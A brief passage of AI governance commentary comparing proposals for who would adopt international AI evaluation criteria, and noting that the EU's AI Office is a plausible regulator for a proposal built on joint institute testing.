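The proposals that specify who would adopt the criteria need new international agreements, which would be hard to reach while the United States opposes giving international bodies authority over AI. Fort's proposal is easier to start because the institutes already run joint tests. It still needs a regulator that wants the result. The EU's AI Office is a plausible candidate and has taken part in those tests.
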